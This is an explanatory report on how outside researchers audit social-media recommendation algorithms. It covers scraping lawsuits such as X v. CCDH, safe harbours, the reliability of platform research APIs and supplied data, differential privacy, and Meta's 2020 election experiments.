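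Even if the auditor has committed no crime, the company can sue for breach of contract. The data firm hiQ won an appeals court ruling that scraping public LinkedIn pages probably did not violate the CFAA, but in 2022 a trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's terms. Consumer Reports' *New Paper* lists copyright as another barrier and says that many auditors can't afford to go to court. But copyright can also help scrapers. X lost another scraping suit in May 2024 partly because of copyright law, according to Techdirt's *Musk's ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024).

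Auditors in Europe are not clearly safer. Le Merrer and colleagues, who work mainly from French law, conclude that auditors risk prosecution, whatever they find, unless the law or the platform gives them a right to audit. If an auditor tests a job-matching site with real CVs found online that they had no right to use, a judge may also refuse to consider the results.

### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

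In February 2023, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and misinformation, published a report on ten accounts that Twitter had reinstated after Elon Musk bought it. CCDH scraped 9,615 of their public posts and estimated that the accounts would bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising. Twitter, by then renamed X, sued CCDH that July. It claimed that CCDH had broken X's terms of service by scraping, and had separately used another organisation's login to search X data held by Brandwatch, an analytics company. X demanded at least tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

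Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". The contract claim failed because X could not connect its losses to the scraping. Advertisers had left because of the report's content, and X conceded that it had alleged no damage from scraping without publication. To recover for harm to its reputation, X would have had to sue for defamation, which it had chosen not to do. CCDH also could not have foreseen such losses when it accepted Twitter's terms in 2019, years before Musk changed the company's policies.

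X then offered to add the cost of investigating the scraping, which its lawyers said had taken dozens of staff hours or perhaps more than a hundred. Breyer did not find this plausible, because CCDH's report had already stated which tool CCDH used and what it collected.

The CFAA claim, which concerned only the Brandwatch data, failed for a similar reason. A company suing under the Act must show at least $5,000 in losses from technological harm, such as corrupted files. X had spent money on an internal investigation and lawyers, but the data was intact and the servers belonged to Brandwatch.

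The ruling protects auditors less than it may seem to. Breyer did not decide whether X could enforce its ban on scraping, or whether the ban covered a tool that used Twitter's own search function. He also distinguished CCDH's small collection from commercial scraping on a scale that could overload servers, so an auditor who needs millions of pages can't count on the same outcome.

X appealed, arguing that the case was about data security rather than speech, according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the appeal on 30 September 2026. It had not ruled by early December, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's case page, *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges appeared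 sceptical of X's arguments and that one questioned its claim for contract damages. If they uphold the ruling solely on the question of damages, auditors still won't know whether a ban on scraping is enforceable. CCDH has been defending its report, which was based on fewer than 10,000 public posts, for more than three years.

### The case for blocking

Providers have good reasons to restrict scraping. A volunteer who installs an extension can consent to sharing their own data, but not their friends' posts and comments that appear on their screen. Facebook's spokesman defended the NYU ban by citing the $5 billion FTC fine that followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic had harvested users' data through a personality quiz.

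Scraping also reduces people's control over their posts. X argued in court that users expect to be able to edit or delete their posts, which they can't do to a scraper's copy. Breyer dismissed this argument for the ten accounts, whose posts had a vast audience. It would be stronger for a teenager's comments to a few friends.

It is also hard to tell a researcher's script from a data harvester's, because the two send much the same requests. Suppose 1,000 harvesters scrape a site for every researcher who does (the numbers are invented). A filter that admits every researcher and only 1% of harvesters would still let in ten harvesters for each researcher. Asking scrapers to state their purpose wouldn't help much, since harvesters can lie.

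This is a good argument for blocking anonymous scrapers, but a weaker one for banning researchers whom the platform can identify. By Clark's own account, Facebook had spent months discussing access with the NYU team. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research*, whose author had discussed the issue with Facebook staff for years, accepts that privacy was a real concern but concludes that the company also considered how research could damage its reputation and finances. Registering researchers in advance would solve the identification problem, but it would also alert the platform to the audit.

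### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith and follow set rules, for example on handling private data. It can cover lawsuits, account bans or both. A promise not to sue would not have helped the NYU team, which lost its accounts without a lawsuit.

Much of the recent pressure for safe harbours comes from people who test AI models. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that AI companies deter safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. The talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* proposes that companies voluntarily commit to protecting good-faith research. It warns that researchers outside elite institutions have the most to fear, because companies give explicit permission only to researchers they select.

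By late 2026, most of the safe harbours in force covered only security research:

- The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the CFAA, as CyberScoop recounts. The policy restrains prosecutors but doesn't stop a company from suing.
- IBM (2025) protects people who access a computer solely to test for or investigate a security flaw.
- GitHub, the code-hosting service, promises not to sue researchers in its bug bounty programme for accidental or good-faith violations of its policy, and exempts them from some site rules.

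These policies do not protect an auditor who shows that a feed favours one party, because that is not a security flaw. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, launched a safe harbour for good-faith AI research (HackerOne, 2026). It covers work beyond conventional security, but protects researchers only from organisations that adopt it.

No US federal statute gives algorithm auditors a general safe harbour. The EU instead requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data, and has fined X partly for failing to do so.

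A voluntary promise has limits even when it covers the right kind of research. The company usually judges what counts as good faith and can withdraw the promise. It also cannot waive other people's claims, so users whose data an auditor mishandles could still complain to a privacy regulator.

### The audits that don't happen

Legal threats can stop research even if no court rules against an auditor. Breyer cites a survey of 167 academics and researchers which found that more than 100 studies of X had been cancelled, stalled or redirected, a large number for such a small field. Over half of those interviewed said they feared that X would sue them over their findings or data. People whose projects had suffered were probably more likely to respond, so the survey can't show what share of all research on X was affected.

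Fear of a lawsuit probably suppresses more critical studies than favorable ones. As the civil-liberties groups supporting CCDH pointed out, X would have had no damages to claim if the report had praised it. Suppose 40 of 100 completed audits find a serious problem, and fear of a lawsuit stops half of those 40 from being published. Readers then see 80 audits, of which 25% report a serious problem instead of 40%.

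Obstruction can also skew published research towards findings of harm. Campaigning groups with lawyers and a strong view of the platform may carry on when a cautious university department gives up, and they may choose questions that favour finding harm. CCDH, for example, studied ten accounts it picked because they were notorious. Even if its findings are accurate for those ten, they are weak evidence about hate speech on X as a whole. Studying that would take a much larger sample and therefore much more scraping.

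## What changes when the provider supplies the data?

A provider holds the records that outside auditors struggle to collect. If it shares those records, an auditor can count hateful posts across a whole platform without running a scraper. In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to a court's approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. Sock puppets could show that the limits appear on the screen, but only Meta knows whether teenagers as a whole now spend less time on Instagram at night.

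In exchange, the auditor comes to depend on the provider's choices about which people, posts and fields to include, and what each field means.

### Research APIs and secure rooms

TikTok launched its Research API in 2023. Approved researchers can use it to search for, say, all public videos with the hashtag #vaccine from the past 30 days. Each request returns up to 100 videos with their descriptions, dates and view counts, and the limit is 1,000 requests a day. The queries don't come from a user account, so personalisation doesn't affect the results.

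Getting data from the provider saves researchers a great deal of work. In *Harnessing Big Data, Hindered by Bias*, Bai and Gu (2026) looked up the videos of 14 British and American comedians through the provider's API, by hand and through a commercial service. The API found the most videos and supplied 22 variables, eight of which weren't available elsewhere. But it had transcripts for only about 10% of the videos, and more of them for American men than for the other comedians. A study that relied on the transcripts to learn what comedians joked about during the pandemic would have drawn mostly on those men.

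TikTok also decides what the API leaves out. The API excludes videos by creators who are under 18 or in Canada, and new videos can take 48 hours to appear.

Other providers keep the data in a secure environment, usually a remote computer that researchers log in to. The Meta Content Library covers public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Researchers can browse it on a web page, but must work inside such an environment to analyse posts in bulk. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, their code often needs approval, and reviewers check the results before researchers can export them. Researchers also can't combine the posts with other data, such as a survey of users, unless Meta agrees in writing.

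Meta provides at most 500,000 comments a week, but the ten most-discussed posts that Instagram and TikTok showed to a sock puppet account had between 240,000 and 3.2 million comments each.

TikTok's secure room is mainly for researchers outside universities. It allows some analysis of minors' videos, which the ordinary API excludes, but TikTok can monitor all the work, and its staff check the results of larger queries before releasing them. KInIT's *When Research APIs Close the Door* describes requesting API access in 2025 and getting the secure room instead, with a login that didn't work. A secure room protects users' privacy well, but it lets the provider see what the auditor is looking for.

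### Checking supplied posts against real feeds

The best way to test supplied data is to collect some independently and look for it in the provider's version. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer ran one sock puppet on Instagram during the 2024 US election campaign and one on TikTok around the 2025 German election, and recorded more than 4,000 posts. They could retrieve about 50% of the Instagram posts and 75% of the TikTok videos through the official tools.

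The two gaps seem to have different causes. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, a rule that by itself excluded 49% of what the puppet saw. Meta cut the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. Those thresholds would have excluded 11% and 2.5%. The 50% figure is therefore out of date, but it shows that the provider's choice of threshold can greatly affect how much data auditors get.

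On TikTok, most of the missing videos had probably left the platform. By 4 March 2025, 23% of the videos the puppet had seen were no longer online. Political videos disappeared faster, with 54% still available, against 79% of the others. Political videos had made up about 9.7% of the feed but, on these figures, only about 6.8% of what remained. An auditor who collected the videos a few weeks late would have underestimated the political share by almost a third. Keeping an early copy doesn't solve this, since both companies require researchers to delete posts that are no longer available.

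The tools also returned only 42% of the data fields that Instagram sends to a browser, and 17% of TikTok's. These figures are weak evidence of a serious gap, because many fields are of no use to researchers, the Instagram count comes from a single post, and the TikTok count dates from 2023. But the missing Instagram fields seem to include fact-checking labels and limits on sharing, which would help an auditor see how the platform treated a post.

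Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, ran a larger test using links to about 260,000 videos from data donated by TikTok users. The API returned nothing for 70,239 of them. A scraper showed that about 36% of these were no longer public. The team recovered about 12,000 of the missing videos by repeating the requests, partly because one deleted video in a batch of 100 could stop the API from returning public ones. About one in eight of the original 260,000 videos were still public on TikTok but unavailable to researchers through the API.

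Of the 70,239 videos that the API failed to return, nearly 10,000 were adverts and many others came from Canada. The API also omitted some of TikTok's own videos, including one with more than 30 million views in which its chief executive responded to a proposed US ban. The team found no explanation for about a fifth of the missing videos. The API doesn't indicate why a video is missing, so the team could tell deleted videos from withheld ones only by using the scraper.

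Even when the API returns a video, the numbers it gives for that video may be wrong. Pearson, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the margin of error*, found that before July 2024 the API often reported view counts many times lower than those on TikTok's website. TikTok seems to have fixed this later in 2024, but too late to help studies already published.

Mismatches can occur even when both tools work as designed. In *WhichTok?*, Jeon, Moy and colleagues (2026) sent the same hashtags and keywords to TikTok's API and to a commercial scraper, and the two sets of results had no videos in common. The API returns the newest videos first, and users post millions of videos an hour, so the API's results for the keyword "fyp" covered just six minutes. The scraper collected what TikTok's search pages display, mostly popular videos from several years. A researcher using the API would therefore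 describe a very different platform from one using the scraper.

The "random" setting in TikTok's API delivered only about 10% of the videos requested. Without a full list of TikTok's videos, nobody outside the company can check whether the selection is random.

### The Social Science One error

The best-known fault in supplied data went unnoticed for about two years. It was in a Facebook dataset that Social Science One, a research consortium launched after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, gave to academics. The dataset covered every web link that users had shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017, with counts of views, clicks and shares by age, gender and country.

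On 10 September 2021, Facebook announced that the US figures it had given misinformation researchers left out everyone without a detectable political leaning, about half of its American users. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the data covered only people who had engaged with political pages enough for Facebook to infer their politics. According to Feinberg in *The Independent*, the researcher Fabio Giglietto had found the error.

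Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, measured the damage. In the original data, fake news received 10% of clicks on links. In the corrected data it received 7%, because the missing users clicked on it less. The error had therefore made Facebook look worse than it was, which fits the company's account that it was an accident. (Deliberate falsification is a separate problem.)

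But in a representative sample of internet users, fake news received only 2.5% of clicks from Facebook. The rest of the difference came from the rule of 100 public shares. People tend to share fake news publicly more often than other links they see, so the rule kept a larger share of fake news than of other links. When Allen and colleagues applied the same rule to the representative sample, fake news's share of clicks rose to 7% there too.

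The rule that Facebook had disclosed from the start therefore distorted the estimated share of fake news more than the hidden error did. Even researchers who knew about the rule could have overstated that share almost threefold.

### Published totals

Many providers publish only aggregate statistics, such as how many posts they removed for hate speech in a quarter. These statistics are easy to use and reveal little about individuals, but the auditor has to accept the provider's definitions. *Public versus Less-Public News Engagement on Facebook* (2023) describes two Facebook tools that gave different engagement counts for the same news link. One tool counted every post containing the link, while the other counted only posts that displayed a preview of it.

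Errors in totals are also hard to spot. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found conflicting figures in Meta's content moderation statistics, and Meta never acknowledged the conflicts. The accounting firm Ernst & Young had reviewed one quarter and judged Meta's controls effective, but that quarter had the second-lowest rate of conflicts (27 of 2,192 figures). Meta also rounds its numbers, which may hide further conflicts.

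Totals can still provide evidence of discrimination. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax authority's system for detecting fraud in childcare benefits. The institute could not see individual records or query the model. It had only *confusion matrices*, tables that count a system's correct and incorrect predictions of each kind, but its comparison between groups served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

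### Cut-down and synthetic records

Individual records let the auditor choose the comparisons, but providers often reduce the data first to protect privacy. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher's *Access Denied* (2025) measured how this affects an audit. They built two models, then audited them as outsiders with data of varying quality. One model used records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia to predict who would reoffend within three years. The other used 221,702 survey records from low-income New Yorkers to predict who had public health insurance.

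The researchers set aside 30% of each dataset for the audit and compared the models' predictions across racial groups. For the parole model, the main measure was the gap between the shares of Black and white people predicted to reoffend. For the insurance model, it was the average of the gaps in false positive rate and true positive rate.

Both models had fairly small gaps. The researchers therefore made a high-disparity version of each by reassigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group and the rest to the other group.

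An audit with the full data gave a 95% confidence interval for each gap. The table shows how often estimates from poorer data fell inside that interval, averaged over both datasets, both levels of disparity and three measures of the gap.

| What the auditor received | Estimates inside the full-data interval |
|---|---|
| 80%, 30% or 3% of the audit records | 90%, 68%, 22% |
| Records without 1, 6 or 12 of the 18 input features | 60%, 26%, 15% |
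| Records with 1%, 5% or 20% of the disadvantaged group's values missing from the five main features | 72%, 37%, 6% |
| Synthetic records | 4% to 9%, depending on the generator |

An estimate outside the interval can still lead to the right conclusion, especially if the true gap is large. Smaller samples mainly make the estimates vary more in both directions. When the true gap in the parole model was 7 percentage points, over 10% of samples of 1,000 people pointed to the wrong group as the one the model disadvantaged, as did a quarter of samples of 500 people.

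Missing inputs are more dangerous because they tend to push the estimate in one direction. Suppose a model predicts that anyone with three or more past arrests will reoffend. In this invented example, that is 40% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 20 points. If the arrest field is blank for a third of group A and the model treats a blank as no arrests, it flags only 27% of group A, and the gap appears to be 7 points. If the field is blank for everyone, the model flags nobody and the gap falls to zero.

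The same missing values can also create a gap. If 20% of both groups had three or more arrests, the model would flag only 13% of group A, and the auditor would see a difference that doesn't exist. Zaccour and colleagues found that values missing from one group reduced large gaps and exaggerated small ones.

However, their high-disparity test probably overstates how much disparity missing data can hide. It assigned people to groups based on the model's original predictions, so almost anything that changed those predictions would shrink the gap between groups.

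A provider can avoid the problem of missing inputs by supplying the model's decision for each person. The auditor can then compare decisions directly, and removing other columns does not affect the result. Without either the decisions or a way to query the model, the auditor has to train a copy. This worked about as well for the same number of records used in the audit itself, if the auditor knew the model's type and settings and had complete data. But most of the records were used to train the copy, so the auditor needed a much larger dataset.

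Synthetic data performed worst. A generator learns statistical patterns from real records and produces records of imaginary people that follow those patterns. In theory, this gives the auditor detailed data without harming anyone's privacy. Zaccour and colleagues tried four generators and drew 100 synthetic samples per dataset from each. In the records from one generator, PrivBayes, the groups appeared to be treated equally whether the true gap was small or large. The other three preserved some of the gap but underestimated it, and in the high-disparity tests none of their estimates fell inside the full-data interval.

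A likely reason is that generators reproduce common patterns best and lose unusual cases, which more often belong to minorities. A gap in a model's predictions also depends on many weak links between race, the inputs and the outcome. A generator that drops some of those links can produce records that look realistic individually but no longer show the gap.

### Differential privacy

Adding noise to totals worked much better than inventing people. *Differential privacy* sets a limit on how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by one person, and let *M* be the procedure that produces the published figure. The procedure is *ε*-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

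P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

A smaller *ε* means more privacy. At *ε* = 0.1, any result is at most about 11% more likely with a given person in the data than without them, since *e*^0.1 ≈ 1.105.

To achieve this for a count, the provider adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with a sharp peak at zero and a scale of 1/*ε*. The numerator is 1 because adding or removing one person changes the count by at most one. At *ε* = 0.1, the scale is 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 people.

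Suppose a model flags 400 of 1,000 people in group A and 300 of 1,000 in group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. The provider adds noise and publishes 412 and 291. The auditor calculates a gap of 12.1 points, which is slightly too large but leads to the same conclusion. Nobody can tell from the published figures whether a particular person was in the data.

The noise is about 14 people regardless of group size. With 10,000 people in each group, it shifts the gap by about 0.2 points (one standard deviation). With 1,000, the shift is about 2 points, roughly as much as ordinary sampling error, and with 100 it is about 20 points, which would hide the true difference. Noisy totals are therefore least reliable for small groups, such as young women from one minority, who may need both the audit and the privacy most.

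Zaccour and colleagues' results follow this pattern. With all the audit records (about 7,750 for parole and 66,500 for insurance), 95% of estimates fell inside the full-data interval at *ε* = 0.1, 84% at 0.05, and 40% at 0.01. With 1,000 records, the provider had to relax *ε* to about 0.5 before the auditor could rely on the conclusions.

Noisy totals still limit what the auditor can investigate. Each additional table about the same people weakens their privacy further, so ten overlapping tables at *ε* = 0.1 give a combined *ε* of up to 1. The provider therefore has to limit the number of tables, and an auditor who finds a gap may not get the ones needed to explain it. The researchers' summary for general readers, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), recommends publishing such totals as a minimum and letting auditors analyse real records in secure environments.

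### Rates, trends and causes

Supplied data is most useful for measuring how common something is. A study the size of Gauthier's would probably miss a harm that affects one in 10,000 people, but complete records for ten million users would include about 1,000 people affected by it. The auditor could then find out what those people have in common, if the records show what each person saw.

Data from the provider also lets auditors study the past, whereas sock puppets can only record what the platform shows them while they run. But gaps in an archive can look like trends. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) reports that the API delivered at most 65% of the videos requested, and only about 500 a month for most of 2018. A topic that seems to take off in 2019 may therefore just be better covered from then on. *Issues with the TikTok Research API and its effect on researchers*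 (Coelho, Barthelemess and Geissler, 2024) adds that server errors made some periods impossible to study.

Ranking is harder to study with supplied data. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) reviewed the research tools of X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta up to December 2024. None provided removed posts or showed how much the algorithm had amplified a post. Auditors can ask for more, but *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have to request specific data without knowing what platforms collect.

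Auditors can partly fill this gap by combining supplied data with their own. In the earlier example, a feed doubled the right's share of political posts. Auditors could use a good content library to measure that share among all available posts, and data from volunteers' browsers to measure it on users' screens. Comparing the two would reveal the doubling, but not the stage at which it happened.

Even perfect records from the provider describe only the algorithm that ran. They don't show what the same users would have seen, or how they would have behaved, under a different one. To compare the two across the whole platform, the provider has to run an experiment.

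## What can be tested when the provider runs queries or experiments?

If the provider runs tests instead of only supplying records, the auditor can choose the input and see how the live system responds. In a *query*, the auditor submits a post or an advert, and the provider returns the ranking model's scores for it without showing the item to anyone. In an *experiment*, or A/B test, the provider changes the system for a random group of real users and compares them with a control group.

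### Querying the ranking model

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, set out a way for a platform to answer such queries without handing over its code or its users' data. Their main example is an advert for a job:

1. The auditor uploads the advert with two lists of people, one of men and one of women.
2. The platform computes a relevance score for each person, which predicts how likely that person is to engage with the advert.
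3. The platform counts how many people in each group got each score, adds random noise to every count (differential privacy) and returns the results.
4. The auditor compares the two distributions.

The noise protects people's privacy, because scores can reveal personal facts. If a platform rates an advert for disability insurance as highly relevant to someone, that person may well be disabled. For the lists, the auditor can recruit volunteers who consent to the test and can supply facts the platform may not have, such as their qualifications. Platforms already let advertisers upload lists of customers, so much of the software needed for the test exists.

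An outside auditor who buys adverts learns only who saw them, which depends on an auction as well as on the relevance score. Suppose a job advert is aimed at equal numbers of men and women, with the same relevance score and the same bid for both. If a clothing retailer outbids the employer for half of the women and nobody outbids it for the men, two-thirds of the people who see the job advert will be men. The auditor could easily blame the ranking model for a gap that another advertiser caused. A gap may also arise because men and women spend different amounts of time on the site while the advert is running.

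A query removes both confounding factors because it involves no auction and the platform can hold the time of day and the user's session length constant when it computes the scores.

Outside auditors needed years to rule out other explanations for biased ad delivery. Imana and colleagues trace the first evidence of it to a 2013 study, but another team could not attribute the bias to Facebook's own algorithm until 2019. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) then added a control for job qualifications. Even Twitter's own staff, who found that its feed amplified right-leaning political posts more, could not establish why, because they measured how often people saw posts.

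Imana and colleagues work out only the job advert case in full, but they intend the method for political posts too. For the feed in the earlier example, an auditor could submit matched posts from the left and the right and compare their scores for the same users. This would test the ranking models separately from candidate selection and the filters.

Equal scores don't guarantee equal delivery, however. Retailers may outbid the employer to reach women, who then see the job advert less often than men and are just as disadvantaged as if the scores were biased. The method also relies on the platform to run the same model it uses for real adverts and to report the scores truthfully. Imana and colleagues assume it will, mainly because they expect the law to punish cheating. They leave a trial with a real platform to future work.

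### What the noise costs

Imana and colleagues compare only people who are qualified for the job, since an employer may legitimately prefer them. Let *R*(*x*) be the score for person *x*, and let *a* and *b* be the two groups. The model passes if, for every possible score *y*,

|P[*R*(*x*) = *y* | group *a*, qualified] − P[*R*(*x*) = *y* | group *b*, qualified]| ≤ *α*,

where *α* is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate. Write |*A*| for the number of groups, |*Y*| for the number of possible scores and *δ* for the accepted risk of a wrong answer. Without noise, the auditor needs at least

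*n* = (2/*α*²) ln(2|*A*||*Y*|/*δ*)

qualified people in each group. With noise, the requirement becomes

*n* = (8/*α*²) ln(3|*A*||*Y*|/*δ*).

For two groups, 100 possible scores, a tolerated gap of 20 percentage points and a 5% risk of error, this gives 450 people per group without noise and 1,879 with it, or about 4.2 times as many. The factor cannot exceed 6.34.

Most of the increase arises because the proof splits the permitted error equally between sampling and noise. Halving the permitted sampling error requires four times as many people. An equal split is about right for strong privacy, with *ε* near 0.1, but the fourfold figure is cautious at *ε* = 1. The noise is then usually only a person or two per count, so the auditor could allow almost all the error for sampling, and the same inequalities would require only about 700 people per group.

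The size of the gap affects how many people the auditor needs more than the noise does. To check for a gap of 5 points instead of 20, the auditor would need about 7,200 people per group without noise and 30,000 with it. Recruiting that many qualified volunteers would be hard, although the platform could help by drawing a random sample of its users.

With 100 possible scores, the test can also miss blatant discrimination. Suppose the men's scores are spread evenly from 51 to 100 and the women's from 1 to 50. Each score then goes to 2% of one group and nobody in the other, so the largest gap is 2 percentage points and the model passes, even though every man outscores every woman. The auditor can avoid this by comparing the share of each group *above* each score, which Imana and colleagues suggest for continuous scores. In this example, the gap at a score of 50 would be 100 percentage points.

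### Meta's 2020 election experiments

The best-known experiments that a platform has run with outside academics took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. *Science* and *Nature* published the first results in July 2023.

The academics and Meta's researchers designed the studies together. The lead academic authors had the final say on the text and on the analysis plans, which they registered before any data was available. Meta changed the feeds and paid for the project, while the academics took no money from the company. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the same project, adds that Meta and the survey organisation NORC collected the data. Meta also wrote the code that prepared the raw platform data, and the academics reviewed it.

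In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues tested whether echo chambers make people more partisan. They recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their Facebook feeds, and 23,377 completed at least one survey after the election. For about half of them, Facebook moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. It used the strongest demotion that didn't leave some people with almost empty feeds.

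Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treatment group saw. The share from sources on the other side was higher in the treatment group, at 27.9% compared with 20.7%, but the share from sources with no clear leaning increased more. The treatment group also saw slightly less uncivil content and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation.

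None of this measurably changed participants' attitudes. The team tested eight outcomes, including extreme views, belief in false claims and *affective polarisation* (how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other). For each, they could rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

The other two experiments changed the feed in different ways:

- Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, while those on Facebook saw less that was uncivil.
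- *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes a trial that removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events.

Neither change significantly affected polarisation. The participants were unusually heavy users, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by New York University's CSMaP research centre. Those who kept the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more.

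The null results are more convincing than those of a small study, but they address a narrow question. In the like-minded experiment, the average treated participant saw 92 like-minded posts a day, against 143 in the control group. Political content made up about 7% of the median Facebook user's feed. If that share also held for the 51 posts removed, only three or four of them were political. The experiment also ran for three months at the end of a bitter election campaign, when people were unlikely to change their views. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, for ethical reasons, and acknowledge that an increase might have a larger effect.

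Cunningham (2023) points out that participants answered the surveys while their feeds were still altered. The results therefore show the effect of a changed feed over weeks or months, but not the effect of years of use before the study.

### "Independence by permission"

The academics asked Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the project. He followed more than 500 hours of meetings, interviewed 41 people and read emails and drafts. He wrote in *Science* that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for other collaborations because the academics had "independence by permission". He explained why in Hendrix's interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023).

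Wagner's most important objection is that Meta let the academics propose switching off a feature or the whole algorithm, but not invent new treatments. This restriction may have excluded the most informative tests. On X, Piccardi and colleagues got their effect by targeting hostile political posts directly, whereas Meta's partners tested much less targeted changes.

The academics also had no access to raw data about individual users. They checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said that the team could have used network data, and that another paper in the project was using a different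 kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing those papers before the others. Wagner accepts that there was an innocent reason for this order, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. But the first headlines were mostly about Facebook not causing polarisation, while at least 13 papers were still to come.

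Meta responds in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout" and that it did not pay them. Much of this is consistent with Wagner's account, in which the academics won the arguments about methods and controlled the text, and Meta could not block a paper over findings it disliked. Hendrix also quotes Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, as saying that the studies added to research showing "little evidence" that Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Hardly anyone had argued that social media was the only cause. *Science* objected to Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

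Meta and Wagner are largely talking about different stages of the research. The academics were independent once Meta had agreed to an experiment, but they depended on Meta for which experiments they could run and what data they could get. The published results are still good evidence about the treatments that were tested, though much weaker evidence that no change to Facebook's feed would reduce polarisation.

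### A feed that changed during the study

In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues raised a different problem, that Meta had changed Facebook's feed during the study period. Tech Policy Press links their concerns to Meta's "break glass" measures, the emergency steps the company took around the 2020 election.

The criticism matters most for the chronological experiment, because the ordinary feed was the baseline and a temporary change to it could distort the result. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that untrustworthy sources supply 3% of a chronological feed and 4% of Facebook's usual algorithmic feed. The usual algorithm then raises their share by a third. If emergency measures cut the algorithmic figure to 2% for the duration of the study, the experiment will show that the algorithm lowers their share by a third.

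Guess and colleagues found more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed than in the algorithmic one. Information for Practice, a research digest, describes the study as finding that Facebook's algorithms "were not major drivers of misinformation" during the election. That conclusion may hold only for the feed as Meta ran it in those months. If Meta had made its algorithmic feed unusually free of untrustworthy content, the finding on attitudes would also be less general, because participants who switched to the chronological feed would have left a milder feed than the usual one.

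The comparison is still fair for the algorithm running at the time, because Meta randomly assigned people to the two feeds during the same weeks. Any experiment on a live platform has this limit, since companies constantly adjust their ranking. The emergency measures are less of a problem for the like-minded experiment, because both of its groups had algorithmic feeds and the measures would have affected both.

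The defence leaves the result for an ordinary month unknown. Readers would need at least a dated list of the changes to ranking, and preferably a second experiment run after Meta withdrew the emergency measures. Outside auditors face the same problem, as Gauthier's team acknowledged about X, but Meta was a partner in this research and knew what it was changing.

### Provider-run and outside experiments compared

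The two outside experiments on X studied the same broad question as Meta's, so the comparison shows fairly clearly what the provider's help adds.

| | Meta's 2020 experiments | Outside experiments on X |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23,377 in the like-minded experiment | 727 and 529 in Piccardi's two trials; 4,965 in Gauthier's |
| How the feed changed | Meta's servers altered it | A browser extension reordered posts, or participants switched X's own setting |
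| Record of what people saw | Facebook's own logs for the whole study | Extension data from desktop browsers; Gauthier's team mostly relied on participants to report which feed they used |
| Choice of treatment | Academics, within limits set by Meta | Researchers, within what a browser or X's settings allowed |

The provider's main contribution is precision. The like-minded experiment had 32 times as many participants as Piccardi's larger trial, which makes its estimates up to about 5.7 times as precise (the square root of 32). Meta could also describe all of Facebook's active adult users in the United States, with more confidence than any volunteer sample would allow. Nyhan and colleagues used Meta's figures to show that the median user got about half of their feed from like-minded sources, but only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of it from them.

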